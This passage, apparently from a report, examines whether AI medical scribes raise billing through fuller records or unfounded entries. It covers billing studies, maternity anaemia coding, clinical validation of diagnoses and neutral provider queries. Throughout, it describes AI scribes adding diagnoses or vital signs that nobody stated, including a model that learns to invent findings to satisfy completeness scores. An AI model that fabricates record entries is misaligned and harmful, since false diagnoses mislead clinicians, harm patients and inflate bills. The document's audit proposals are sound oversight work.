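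A hospital can check for this by auditing pairs of visits by the same patient. Reviewers would list the fabricated entries in the first signed note, look for them in the second, and mark whether a person copied each repeated entry or the scribe retrieved it. They would have to check any finding that appears in both notes against the recording of the first visit rather than the first note. The hospital would therefore have to keep that recording until after the second visit, which could be six months or more for a patient with a chronic disease.

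## Testing whether higher billing reflects better records or unfounded entries

Once a clinician signs a note, its contents can also be used for billing. Several health systems have reported higher billing after introducing AI scribes. In January 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, held an off-the-record meeting of hospitals, insurers and investors. Its director told STAT that all three groups thought it "quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity" (Trang, 2026). Coding intensity is the average level or severity of the billed codes, and it can rise because records are better or because they contain unfounded entries.

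### Four explanations and the evidence that separates them

| Explanation | What it might look like in the cough visit |
|---|---|
| Extra work | The doctor has time to treat a second complaint, or to see another patient that day |
| Fuller recording | She has always renewed the amlodipine at such visits but used to leave it out of her notes, and the draft includes it |
| Generous reading | She says nothing about a blood pressure of 138/84, and the draft calls it "hypertension, not at goal" |
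| Unfounded entry | The assessment adds "chronic kidney disease, stable", which nobody mentioned and the chart doesn't contain |

Only the unfounded entry is plainly a fabrication. The generous reading is an inference, which reviewers may or may not accept.

Any test needs a comparison group, because billing also changes for reasons unrelated to scribes. *Effect of a National VHA Medical Scribe Pilot on Provider Productivity* describes a randomised trial of human scribes in the US veterans' health system. In cardiology, visits per full-time clinician fell by 17 in the group with scribes and by 32 in the group without them. A before-and-after comparison of the scribe group alone would have made scribes appear to reduce visits.

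A comparison group shows how much an AI scribe changed billing but not why. To find out why, coders who don't know which notes came from an AI draft could assign each visit a billing level twice, once from the note and once from the recording and chart. The hospital would compare both levels with the one it billed, for visits before and after it adopted the scribe.

| Explanation | Level supported by the recording and chart | Level supported by the note | Level billed |
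|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Fuller recording | Unchanged | Rises to match the recording | Rises |
| Generous reading | Unchanged | Unchanged, or rises because of an inferred claim | Rises |
| Unfounded entry | Unchanged | Rises because of an unsupported claim | Rises |

Saul Weiner and colleagues compared notes with recordings in this way for visits without AI, but none of the studies of AI scribes and billing below did. To make the comparison, a hospital would have to record visits for a few weeks before its clinicians start using AI drafts. Examinations that clinicians don't describe aloud would be less of a problem here than in a fabrication audit, because the extent of the examination no longer affects the billing level of an office visit.

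Treatment data is a weaker substitute. If a diagnosis becomes more common but its usual treatment doesn't, patients probably aren't sicker, though the extra diagnoses could be real and mild. Claim denials are even weaker, as the best billing study illustrates.

### Physician revenue at UCSF

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.2 million outpatient visits at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) from January 2023 to April 2025. Of the 1,565 physicians, 698 adopted one of two commercial scribes. The researchers measured how each adopter's billing changed and subtracted the change over the same weeks among physicians without a scribe. They adjusted for the patient's other illnesses, visit length and several other factors. The two groups' billing moved in parallel before adoption, which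 makes the comparison more believable.

Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs) a week than they otherwise would have (95% interval 0.86 to 2.75). They also had 0.80 more visits a week (0.05 to 1.56) and billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit (0.02 to 0.07). UCSF's summary lists the weekly increases as 5.8% for RVUs and 2.8% for visits. On those figures, roughly half of the extra billing came from seeing more patients, but the interval for visits is so wide that the true share could be anything from almost none to nearly all.

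The remaining increase, about 3% per visit, fits all four explanations, since a doctor can also do more within a visit. Holmgren and colleagues acknowledge this and call for research into whether the extra RVUs reflect more services, more accurate coding or upcoding.

The study found no difference in the share of claims that insurers denied. An accompanying editorial concluded from this that scribes can raise revenue "without compromising billing integrity", according to *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* (Becker's Physician Leadership). Denial rates are weak evidence for that conclusion, because an insurer processing an ordinary office claim sees the codes, usually not the note, and never the visit, so it can't tell an invented diagnosis of kidney disease from a real one. The data also end in April 2025, six months before one large insurer, Cigna, began to reduce high-level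 claims automatically.

Other features of the study could have shifted the estimate in either direction. Physicians chose whether to adopt a scribe, and early volunteers may differ from their colleagues. "Adoption" meant having access to a scribe, so some post-adoption visits had no AI draft, which would make the effect look smaller. The study adjusted for illness using diagnoses from the previous year. If scribes add diagnoses, patients would appear sicker at later visits, and the adjustment could hide part of the rise.

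It is uncertain whether scribes let doctors see more patients. A multisite study cited in *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* found 0.49 extra visits a week, but clinicians quoted in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* said that scribes didn't help them see more people. According to *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025), the scribe vendor Abridge reported an 11% rise in physicians' work RVUs and 14% more risk-adjustment diagnoses per visit at Riverside Health in Virginia. Riverside says scribes haven't led to more visits there, according to Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*. If both accounts are right, the extra billing came from higher charges per visit, which rules out more patients as the explanation but leaves the others open.

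A Massachusetts health system also found better financial productivity with AI drafts, according to I.M. Matters (2025). But a human scribe reviewed and finalised each of those notes, so the result can't be credited to the AI alone.

The UCSF increase is worth $3,044 per physician per year at Medicare rates. This is 1.81 RVUs a week for 52 weeks at about $32 each, so it assumes no holidays and ignores private insurers' higher prices. A much larger figure circulating in policy debates appears in PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), which reports that one multihospital system gained $1,004 per provider per month, or about $12,000 a year, after deploying a scribe. That figure comes from a report that the vendor Suki distributed about its own customers. In October 2026, PHTI published a wider report, *Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare*, which Pennic (2026) covers in *PHTI Releases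 Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste*. Bruce's news story that day, *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (2026), still led with the $1,004 figure.

PHTI also says this health system had "a 5% increase in Level 5 encounters" and a 7% increase in level 4. If level 4 visits started at 40% of the total, a 7% increase could mean a rise to 47% or to 42.8%. Anyone who receives such a figure from a vendor should ask for the counts.

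### Six health systems with no comparison group

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* used insurance claims from six large health systems between 2018 and 2024. The analytics company counted the two highest codes for each kind of office visit as high intensity. The share of visits billed at those codes rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established patients. At one system, the share for new patients rose from 60.5% to 80.0%.

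These increases are large, but the study can't show how much of the growth scribes caused. Trilliant picked the six systems because they had publicly announced that they were adopting AI scribes. It didn't know which doctors used scribes or at which visits, and it had no comparison group. Trilliant also says adoption sped up only in the last two years or so, whereas the study period began in 2018.

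Higher-level coding was rising elsewhere too. In an earlier Trilliant analysis, the share of physician office visits billed at 99214, the second-highest code for established patients, grew from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023. That analysis covers one code rather than two, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that much of the rise at the six systems might have happened without scribes. The billing rules also changed in 2021, in the middle of the study.

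Trilliant looked separately at 2021 to 2024, after the rule change. High-intensity coding of established patients' visits rose in every group of diagnoses, from 63.1% to 72.6% for mental and behavioural disorders but only from 33.1% to 35.0% for ear disease. The rule change is a less likely explanation for a rise in this period, but it remains possible because doctors may have taken several years to adjust.

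Trilliant concludes that fraud is unlikely because it would require "some amount of conspiratorial activity" among scribe vendors or among doctors at unrelated health systems. This argument addresses intent, but unfounded entries can also appear without it. Nobody planned for the model to learn to invent vital signs from a completeness checklist, and two vendors that trained on similar scores could produce similar errors without coordinating. Trilliant also stresses that coding software follows fixed rules, but those rules apply to whatever the note contains, so a correctly coded note can still include a diagnosis that the patient doesn't have.

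### What a one-level rise is worth

Suppose a practice has 10,000 visits a year from established patients, and 6% of those visits are billed one level higher after it buys a scribe. Trilliant gives $10 to $40 as a modest difference between codes. At $25 per visit, the 600 visits would bring in an extra $15,000 a year. The full range would be $6,000 to $24,000.

Three practices could report that result for very different reasons.

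| Why the 600 visits moved up | Practice A | Practice B | Practice C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller recording | 600 | 300 | 0 |
| Generous reading | 0 | 200 | 300 |
| Unfounded entry | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Extra revenue | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |

Revenue is the same at Practice A, which has fixed its records, and Practice C, where 300 patients' records contain something false. Any statistic that counts only billing levels would also be the same for both practices.

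It is also a mistake to treat unchanged billing as evidence that a scribe isn't fabricating entries. A scribe could fabricate examination findings without changing the practice's income from office visits. Increases and decreases in billing can also cancel out. If 100 visits are billed higher because of invented problems and 100 are billed lower by the same amount because the draft records how simple the visit was, average billing stays flat.

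The same arithmetic gives a rough check on vendors' claims. If the whole gain came from billing visits one level higher, $1,004 a month would take between 25 and 100 such visits per provider. That is possible for a busy clinician, but it doesn't show what was in the notes.

### Anaemia after childbirth

The most striking numbers are for hospital stays and come from insurers. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed commercial inpatient claims from April 2022 to March 2025. They did the analysis for Blue Health Intelligence, the analytics partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA). BCBSA's member companies pay these claims and benefit if regulators or the public conclude that hospitals overcharge.

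The analysis covered stays for which a hospital is paid more if it codes a complication or another serious condition. In the 10% of hospitals where the share of stays coded as complex grew fastest, it rose from 46.8% to 59.8%. In the other hospitals, it rose from 51.2% to 55.4%. Part of that difference arises because the hospitals were grouped by their growth.

Maternity care stood out, especially diagnoses of acute posthaemorrhagic anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells after heavy bleeding. The researchers compared hospitals where these diagnoses had increased by more than 30% with the rest.

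| Share of maternity stays | High-growth hospitals, 2022 | High-growth hospitals, 2025 | Other hospitals, 2022 | Other hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia coded | 4.0% | 12.3% | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Blood transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Coding of the diagnosis tripled in the high-growth hospitals, while transfusions barely changed. A threefold rise in new mothers bleeding heavily is implausible, so extra work and sicker patients are poor explanations for the increase.

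The data don't show which of the other three is correct. The high-growth hospitals started at about half the rate of the others, so the first four points of their rise could be an overdue correction, but the next four took them well above the other hospitals. The lack of transfusions doesn't prove that the extra cases were false, because women with milder anaemia may need only iron. Even the hospitals with steady coding recorded about seven cases of anaemia for every transfusion.

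The hospitals may also have changed something other than their software. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* points out that not all hospitals have documentation specialists review maternity records, and that specialists who do review them often record this anaemia, especially after caesareans. A hospital that started such reviews in 2023 could show the same jump without using AI.

One Blue Cross plan audited charts at a hospital system among the country's largest outliers. The system coded the diagnosis in 2.9% of maternity admissions in 2022 and 23.5% in 2024. The plan's senior clinical executive reports that "less than 20% of cases met established clinical criteria".

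This is the strongest evidence in the debate that billed diagnoses lacked support, because it comes from a review of the charts themselves. But the review was done by an insurer auditing its own bills with its own obstetrician. The account omits the number of charts and the criteria, and the plan didn't report the same audit at an ordinary hospital or on charts from 2022, where the failure rate might also have been high. Because the system was an extreme case, its rate is weak evidence about other hospitals.

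In 2024, 23.5% of that hospital system's maternity patients were coded with anaemia. If the audited charts were typical, at most a fifth of those cases met the criteria, or 4.7% of all maternity patients. That could still be more than the 2.9% coded in 2022, so the system may have been missing some real cases before, and then added at least four doubtful ones for every real one.

The audit's "doubtful" category includes both generous readings and unfounded entries. A doctor who labels a small drop in haemoglobin as anaemia has interpreted a real result, while a diagnosis of anaemia with no blood test to support it is invented.

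The study also doesn't show that AI wrote any of these diagnoses. The researchers didn't compare hospitals that used AI with hospitals that didn't. They presumed its use from press releases and national surveys, and noted that the timing matched. They also cite earlier research that found the same shift to costlier codes from 2012 to 2016 and from 2014 to 2019, before these tools existed. BCBSA's press release, *AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs*, is less carefully worded and says the research suggests that AI "is driving higher health care costs".

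If AI caused the higher billing, software other than the scribe may have been responsible. A second BCBSA analysis, published in September 2026, put the extra cost of complex coding at $942 million from 2023 to 2025. Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026) reports that about 70% of that sum came from secondary diagnoses, such as anaemia after bowel surgery. BCBSA wrote that these can come from "single laboratory values", which makes them easy for AI to detect. This fits software that searches the record for billable conditions better than it fits a scribe, which listens to a conversation and would seldom be the first to find an abnormal blood count.

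Wennberg and colleagues also estimate that coding explains about 20% of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member from 2023 to 2024. They based this on what the stays would have cost if the share of complex cases had not changed, so the estimate counts any real increase in how sick patients were as a coding effect. They checked treatment only for the anaemia, so the 20% is closer to an upper limit than to a measurement.

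### Hospitals' case that they were underpaid

The *Fact Sheet* (2026) from the American Hospital Association, which lobbies for hospitals, attributes the rise in coding to an ageing population, more chronic disease, changes in coding rules and the shift of simpler cases out of hospital. As evidence, it cites a rise of about 5% in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. The index is an average of the payment weights of the diagnosis groups that hospitals bill, so more intensive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker. Ageing also can't explain why one diagnosis tripled among new mothers at some hospitals and hardly changed at others.

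A better argument for the higher billing is that clinicians used to leave out work they had done. Dai and colleagues note that busy doctors omit longstanding conditions, understate how complex a decision was and skip details that the coding rules require. An executive quoted by HFMA, the association for US healthcare finance managers, says that many AI tools pick up conditions already in the record that clinicians hadn't documented consistently. On this view, insurers were underpaying until AI scribes corrected the bills.

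Omissions were the most common error in the studies of human notes, but those studies don't support the claim that health systems were underpaid as a result. The notes that Saul Weiner and colleagues checked justified too high a billing level far more often than too low a one. That study was small and predates the 2021 rules, under which forgetting to list a problem in the assessment may matter more. Still, a health system that says it was underpaid should be able to show old recordings, or at least old orders and prescriptions, that support more than it billed.

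Counting diagnoses won't show whether higher billing reflects better records or unfounded entries. In a 2024 study of a Texas cancer practice that Dai and colleagues cite, documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit with a scribe. The additional diagnosis might be the patient's diabetes, which affects her chemotherapy, or a condition she was cured of years ago.

PHTI argues that more intensive coding would raise costs even if every added code were accurate. The consultancy PwC expects medical costs for employers to rise by 9% in 2027 and names AI documentation among the largest causes, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026). But a forecast of higher spending is not evidence that the notes are false. The worry is fair for whoever pays the premiums, but it is about prices, which insurers and hospitals can renegotiate. LaPointe reports that companies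 that make billing tools say much the same, blaming the payment system rather than AI.

### Insurers reduce the codes

Insurers are already responding to higher billing, although its cause remains unsettled. In October 2025, Cigna began lowering many level 4 and 5 visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one, and Aetna Better Health has run similar reviews, according to Dai and colleagues. PHTI describes other insurers that use algorithms to find unusual claims or to compare a doctor's billing levels with those of peers. Several insurers have since paused, delayed or withdrawn such policies after doctors and state regulators objected. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict the use of AI to lower billing codes.

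AHA complains that these programs often cut payment without anyone reading the record, and that insurers often reverse the cuts on appeal. It also accuses insurers of inconsistency, because Medicare Advantage pays them more when their members look sicker. AHA cites a 2025 estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. AHA has an obvious interest in shifting attention to insurers, but both sides do gain from diagnoses in one setting and dispute them in another.

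The main weakness of automatic reductions is that they treat all 600 visits in the worked example alike. Practice A loses money that it earned, while Practice C keeps its false entries and perhaps some of the revenue. Practices that never bought a scribe can also lose money. PHTI and Dai et al. warn that if insurers lower their rates for everyone, small and rural practices will pay for gains that only larger systems received.

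Reductions that depend on documentation may even make the problem worse. If a level 4 visit needs a more detailed note to pass the insurer's screen, vendors have another reason to add detail, and the screen can't detect invented details. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. These audits cost more per claim than an algorithm, but they can catch Practice C without penalizing Practice A.

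## Validating diagnoses before they are coded

Comparing the audio with the signed note can expose a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, but not one that the doctor stated and the patient's findings don't support. Catching an unsupported diagnosis requires checking it against the patient's results, ideally before the bill goes out.

Suppose an 80-kilogram man is in hospital with pneumonia. His creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less, rose from 1.0 mg/dL on Monday morning to 1.2 on Wednesday morning. The AI draft of Wednesday's note lists "acute kidney injury" (AKI), a sudden loss of kidney function, and the doctor signs it.

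### Written down, correctly coded, clinically supported

| Check | Question | Result for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Did the clinician responsible for the diagnosis write it down? | Yes, once the doctor signs |
| Coding | Does the code match the note, and do the reporting rules allow it? | Yes, if the coder picks the code for AKI and the condition affected his care |
| Clinical validation | Do his findings support the diagnosis? | Doubtful |

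A secondary diagnosis in hospital counts as having affected the patient's care if it required evaluation, treatment, a diagnostic procedure, a longer stay or extra nursing. Carr, Ericson and colleagues (2023) warn against confusing this test with clinical validation in *Clinical Validation*, a practice brief from the American Health Information Management Association (AHIMA). A diagnosis can meet every reporting rule without enough evidence that the patient has the condition.

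Clinical validation also differs from an audit for fabricated entries, and a hospital needs both. If the doctor said "he's got some acute kidney injury" and the scribe wrote it down, the entry isn't fabricated, but the diagnosis may still be wrong. If the scribe adds a diagnosis that nobody made, the entry is fabricated even if the patient's results turn out to support it.

### Why a coder can't simply drop a doubtful diagnosis

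Under CDC's *ICD-10-CM FY27 Guidelines* (2026), which have governed US diagnosis coding since October 1, 2026, a coder can assign a code based on the provider's diagnosis alone: "The provider's statement that the patient has a particular condition is sufficient." The coder doesn't test that statement against clinical criteria. The provider is the physician or other practitioner who is legally accountable for the diagnosis. A dietitian's note can supply a patient's body mass index, for example, but the diagnosis of obesity must come from the provider.

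The rule makes some sense, because coders haven't examined the patient and many conditions have no universally accepted definition. In an example from Carr and colleagues, a doctor diagnoses malnutrition from a blood protein level instead of the criteria that a leading nutrition society recommends. The coder still has to report the diagnosis. *Coding Clinic*, the American Hospital Association's official coding advice, also tells hospitals not to omit a documented diagnosis automatically because it does not meet a definition. Coders can ask the provider about a diagnosis, and since fiscal year 2023 the guideline has told them to do so when parts of the record conflict.

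This makes the signature especially important for AI drafts. Software isn't a provider, so "acute kidney injury" in an unsigned draft supports no code, but the same words support one as soon as the doctor signs. But ACDIS and AHIMA's *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026) warn that a doctor's cosignature on a dietitian's note doesn't reliably show agreement with the diagnoses in it. (ACDIS is the Association of Clinical Documentation Integrity Specialists, whose members review records for hospitals.) A quick signature on an AI draft leaves similar doubt about whether the doctor agrees with its diagnoses.

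The guideline determines which code belongs on the bill, but an insurer can still dispute that the patient had the condition. Insurers issue what HealthLeaders calls clinical validity denials when the chart lacks evidence for a billed diagnosis, contradicts itself or doesn't meet the insurer's own criteria. Carr and colleagues describe these as a primary denial tool for many commercial insurers.

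Medicare's 2011 contract terms for recovery auditors, the firms that look for overpayments, defined clinical validation as a separate review of whether the patient has the documented condition. The 2021 terms prohibit the auditors from conducting this review. But Medicare has also advised that the record should contain clinical evidence for every code.

Carr and colleagues suggest that hospitals write the coding guidelines into their contracts with insurers to reduce denials. That would protect a doctor's sound but unconventional diagnosis, but it could equally protect one that a scribe invented and a doctor signed without reading. They also say that most outpatient denials are over whether a condition was reportable or a service was necessary, and seldom over whether the patient had the condition, so clinical validation is mainly a hospital practice.

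### From finding the diagnosis to settling it

Coders, nurses and doctors can do this work if they know enough medicine. The steps below follow the two practice briefs, with additions for AI drafts in steps 1 and 2.

1. Find the diagnosis. Start with conditions that doctors define differently, such as sepsis and malnutrition, and with any diagnosis in an AI draft that nobody said aloud. Software can help, but it may react to a key phrase and miss an examination finding in the same note that contradicts it.
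2. Fix the criteria before looking at the patient's results. A hospital can adopt its own definitions for consistency, though they don't bind insurers, and the treating clinician still makes the final judgement.
3. Gather the findings and treatment, with the source of each. Write "heart rate 120" and leave the word "tachycardia" to the doctor. Include findings that count against the diagnosis.
4. Query a clinician who treated the patient during that stay. A provider query is a written question that asks a clinician to clarify or complete the record.
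5. Record the answer in the chart and keep the query. If the doctor rules the diagnosis out, the record should say so, because otherwise someone may copy the old diagnosis into the discharge summary.
6. Escalate if the answer conflicts with the findings. Another physician can review the case, but one who didn't treat the patient can't answer the query.

Treatment is useful evidence in step 3, but its absence doesn't refute a diagnosis, since some conditions need only monitoring. Insurers are more likely to deny a diagnosis when the monitoring looks routine. Carr and colleagues give the example of anaemia from blood loss after a hip replacement, where a blood count is standard whether or not the patient is anaemic.

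Step 6 leaves a gap when the doctor never answers and escalation fails. ACDIS and AHIMA then advise closing the query and coding from the existing record. For the man with pneumonia, that would leave AKI on the bill with the query unanswered. A stricter hospital could hold the bill until someone answers.

### Does a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 count?

The most widely used definition of AKI comes from Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO), an international guideline group. Under KDIGO (2012), a patient has AKI if any one of three criteria applies.

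| Criterion | What this patient would need | What the record shows | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours | 1.3 or more by Wednesday morning | 1.2, a rise of 0.2 | No |
| Creatinine reaches at least 1.5 times baseline, in a rise known or presumed to have occurred within the past 7 days | 1.5 or more, if his baseline is 1.0 | 1.2 times Monday's value | No, if Monday's value is his baseline |
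| Urine output stays below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour for 6 hours | Less than 40 mL an hour | Nothing yet | Unknown |

The two creatinine results don't support the diagnosis, even allowing for rounding. A value reported as 1.0 is at least 0.95 and one reported as 1.2 is below 1.25, so the true rise is under 0.3.

An earlier result could change the answer. If a clinic measured his creatinine at 0.8 the previous Friday, then 1.2 is 1.5 times that baseline and meets the second criterion. A reviewer who looks only at this week's results would miss the earlier measurement.

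Urine output could also change the answer. If the nursing record shows 180 mL over six hours (about 30 mL an hour), with low output in each hour, he has AKI by this definition, whatever his creatinine. If nobody measured it, the criterion is untested, and the reviewer should write "not recorded". A draft that instead says "urine output adequate" would wrongly suggest that the criterion was tested and not met.

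Without an earlier creatinine or a urine record, the available evidence doesn't support AKI, but the diagnosis could still be correct. The doctor may have a reason that the criteria don't cover, and if so she should write it down.

The hospital should also record which version of the criteria it used. KDIGO has released a draft 2026 guideline for public review, its first major update since 2012, according to its *Acute Kidney Injury*. The draft definition, as shown in KDIGO's feedback form, accepts an abnormality of kidney function or structure within up to seven days, "in the appropriate clinical context". It also adds biomarkers of structural damage, so a patient who does not meet the 2012 creatinine criterion might still qualify.

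### A leading query and a neutral one

A leading query steers the doctor towards an answer. Here are two ways to ask about the man with pneumonia, assuming nobody recorded his urine output.

| Part of the query | Leading | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "AKI confirmation needed" | "Kidney status" |
| Findings | "Elevated creatinine consistent with AKI" | "Creatinine 1.0 mg/dL Monday 06:00, 1.2 mg/dL Wednesday 06:00 (laboratory results). Urine output not recorded (nursing flowsheet)." |
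| Question | "Please confirm AKI, which affects payment for this stay." | "Wednesday's progress note documents acute kidney injury. Please clarify the patient's kidney status." |
| Answers | "Yes, AKI" in bold, or "No" | "AKI ruled out", "AKI confirmed (please document supporting findings)" or "Other explanation (please specify)" |

When someone queries a doctor about a diagnosis, ACDIS and AHIMA bar them from mentioning payment or quality scores, emphasizing a preferred answer or interpreting the findings. The query can include the KDIGO criteria for acute kidney injury (AKI) at the bottom, with the source and without highlighting. A query worded "AKI doesn't meet criteria, please remove" would also be leading, because it pushes the doctor to delete the diagnosis.

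Multiple-choice questions are recommended for clinical validation. A yes-or-no question can clarify a diagnosis already in the record, but it should not be used to introduce a new one, because a tired doctor could add it to the chart with one click.

A sceptic might want stricter guidance. It sets no minimum number of answers, and one sample query, about a patient on home oxygen, offers only "Chronic respiratory failure" and "Other explanation of clinical findings". ACDIS and AHIMA reason that an option isn't leading if the findings support it, but choosing the named diagnosis is still less work than typing an alternative. Both associations represent people who write these queries, and both say insurers shouldn't use the guidance to deny claims.

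### Applying the same test to an AI prompt

ACDIS and AHIMA consider a software message a query if it presents a clinician with a specific diagnosis to consider for a specific patient encounter, even if the vendor calls it a nudge, alert or suggestion. It has to meet the same rules as a query from a person.

Suppose the note doesn't mention AKI, and a prompt reads "Possible AKI. Add to assessment?" above an "Accept" button. This prompt fails the test because it introduces a new diagnosis as a yes-or-no question, cites no findings and offers no other explanation. Better wording could fix all of that, but the results would still not support AKI, and every named answer needs support in the record. The software should probably not show a prompt for a rise of 0.2.

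An AI draft can steer the doctor more strongly than a prompt. If the scribe writes AKI in the assessment when nobody mentioned it, the doctor sees a finished statement, which stays in the note unless they notice and remove it. ACDIS and AHIMA say that automated queries shouldn't fill in the answer field, which is roughly what the scribe has done. Their guidance doesn't specifically cover scribes' draft notes, but its definition of a query is broad enough that a hospital would be wise to treat an unspoken diagnosis in a draft as one.

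Software that codes after the visit can remove even the doctor's chance to object. In *How AI Documentation Tools Are Making Upcoding Worse*, the physician Jared Dashevsky (2026) points out that the doctor may never see the final codes. Well-meant questions can also cause problems. Some of the automated queries that Cohen and colleagues tested required detail that the visit didn't support.

Once a doctor rejects a prompt, nobody should send a manual query about the same diagnosis to reverse that answer unless there are new findings. A hospital can check for such queries by keeping a log of rejected prompts. It can also test the software with pairs of records that differ in only one result, such as a creatinine of 1.2 versus 1.3. It can also count how many prompts would add a diagnosis and how many would question one, because software that only proposes additions is unlikely to catch an invented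 diagnosis.

### Why three mentions are no better than one

Suppose a chart contains two creatinine results and no urine record. If the AI scribe writes "acute kidney injury" in the hospital course, the assessment and the discharge summary, the chart looks more convincing, but the repetition adds no evidence for the diagnosis.

A second mention of acute kidney injury (AKI) is evidence for the diagnosis only if it is more likely to appear when the patient has AKI than when he doesn't. If the scribe copies its own diagnosis into every section, the extra mentions appear whether or not he has AKI, so they don't help a reader tell which is true. A third creatinine result of 1.5 would be evidence, because people with healthy kidneys seldom have a result that high.

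Repeating a diagnosis in the record doesn't help with coding either. ACDIS and AHIMA know of no rule on where or how often a diagnosis must appear, and under the CDC guidelines each code can go on the bill only once per encounter.

One of Carr and colleagues' sample queries concerns a patient diagnosed with severe malnutrition in the admission note, every daily progress note and the discharge summary. The admission note also describes the patient as "well-developed and well nourished" though somewhat underweight. The dietitian recorded 93% of normal weight and a 5% weight loss over the past month. Those findings may or may not amount to severe malnutrition, and repeating the diagnosis doesn't help determine whether they do.

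A scribe that repeats diagnoses could make validation harder. In another sample query, sepsis appears in the admission note but not in later notes, which suggests the doctors may have ruled it out. If a scribe carried every diagnosis forward, reviewers would lose that evidence. Reviewers should therefore trace each diagnosis to its first appearance and count the separate findings that support it rather than the number of times it is mentioned.

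### Federal audits of diagnoses in Medicare Advantage

The clearest government figures on unsupported diagnoses come from Medicare Advantage, where the government pays private insurers more for patients with more serious conditions. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the US health department audits the diagnosis codes behind those payments.

HHS OIG's *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations $462 Million* (2026) examined acute stroke codes that appeared on a physician's record with no matching hospital record that year. Auditors checked the medical records of 97 patients, and none supported the code. OIG estimated that these codes led to $462 million in potential net overpayments for 2021.

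This isn't a new problem. For HHS OIG's *Incorrect Acute Stroke Diagnosis Codes Submitted by Traditional Medicare Providers* (2020), auditors checked the records of 582 patients who had moved from traditional Medicare to a private plan and found that the records did not support acute stroke codes for 580 of them. Physicians had submitted those codes under traditional Medicare, so the errors began before the private insurers were involved.

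An HHS OIG audit of one insurer, Priority Health, covered a wider set of high-risk diagnoses. Records didn't support the codes in 252 of 300 cases from 2018 and 2019, with each case covering one patient for one year. HHS OIG estimated overpayments of at least $4.4 million.

These rates don't apply to diagnoses in general, because OIG chose codes that it already suspected. According to WilmerHale's *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025), the agency's list of suspect patterns includes:

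- an acute stroke with no hospital claim;
- a heart attack with no inpatient claim within 60 days;
- an embolism (a blocked blood vessel) with no anticoagulant drug;
- certain cancers with no surgery, radiation or chemotherapy within six months.

Most of the unsupported codes should have been "history of" codes, which don't raise the payment. Many of these patients had probably had a stroke or heart attack in an earlier year. The fault is usually in the documentation or coding, whereas in the postpartum anaemia audit an insurer tested the diagnoses against clinical criteria. AI scribes could easily turn an old event into a current diagnosis too, for example by listing "stroke" in a draft's assessment when the patient said "I had a stroke in 2019". A hospital can search its own claims for OIG's patterns without reading every note.

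### The Kaiser Permanente settlement

The False Claims Act lets the US government recover money from anyone who knowingly submits false claims to it. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for whether a claim is true. In January 2026, affiliates of the health system Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million over diagnoses they submitted for Medicare Advantage patients, according to the Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*.

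The government alleged that from 2009 to 2018 Kaiser searched patients' past records for diagnoses it hadn't yet submitted, then sent doctors queries urging them to add those diagnoses to the notes of earlier visits, often months and sometimes more than a year after the visit. Many of the added diagnoses allegedly had nothing to do with the visit. Medicare accepts an outpatient diagnosis only if the condition needed care or affected the patient's care at that visit.

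Kaiser also allegedly set diagnosis goals for individual doctors and facilities, tied bonuses to them, and ignored warnings from its own doctors and compliance auditors. The settlement included no finding of liability, and Kaiser didn't admit any, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kaiser Settles Medicare Fraud Allegations for $556 Million* (2026).

Bloomberg Law adds that Cigna paid $172 million over similar claims in 2023. The Department of Justice's *Medicare Advantage Provider to Pay $6.3 Million* describes an earlier, much smaller settlement that also involved invalid Medicare Advantage diagnoses. Group Health Cooperative, by then part of Kaiser, agreed to pay $6,375,000.

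None of these government audits or settlements concerns an AI scribe. The conduct alleged against Kaiser ended in 2018, before scribes based on large language models were on sale. The lack of a scribe case so far is weak reassurance, because these cases take years. One of the two Kaiser whistleblower suits has a 2013 case number, the government filed its own complaint in 2021, and Kaiser settled in 2026.

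The Kaiser allegations are still relevant to AI because software could now do each step faster. ACDIS and AHIMA describe it as inappropriate "mining" to search old records for diagnoses to import when nothing in the current visit prompts the search. An AI scribe with access to the chart could do this before every appointment and put the results straight into the draft. A reviewer can guard against this by asking what in the current visit prompted each diagnosis that came from an old record.

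## Reviewing the draft before it is signed

Every deployment of an AI scribe relies on a clinician to read the draft and correct it before signing. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official documents, finds that guidance documents on AI scribes agree on this check as the main safeguard but differ on what the clinician should look for. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

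### What clinicians catch

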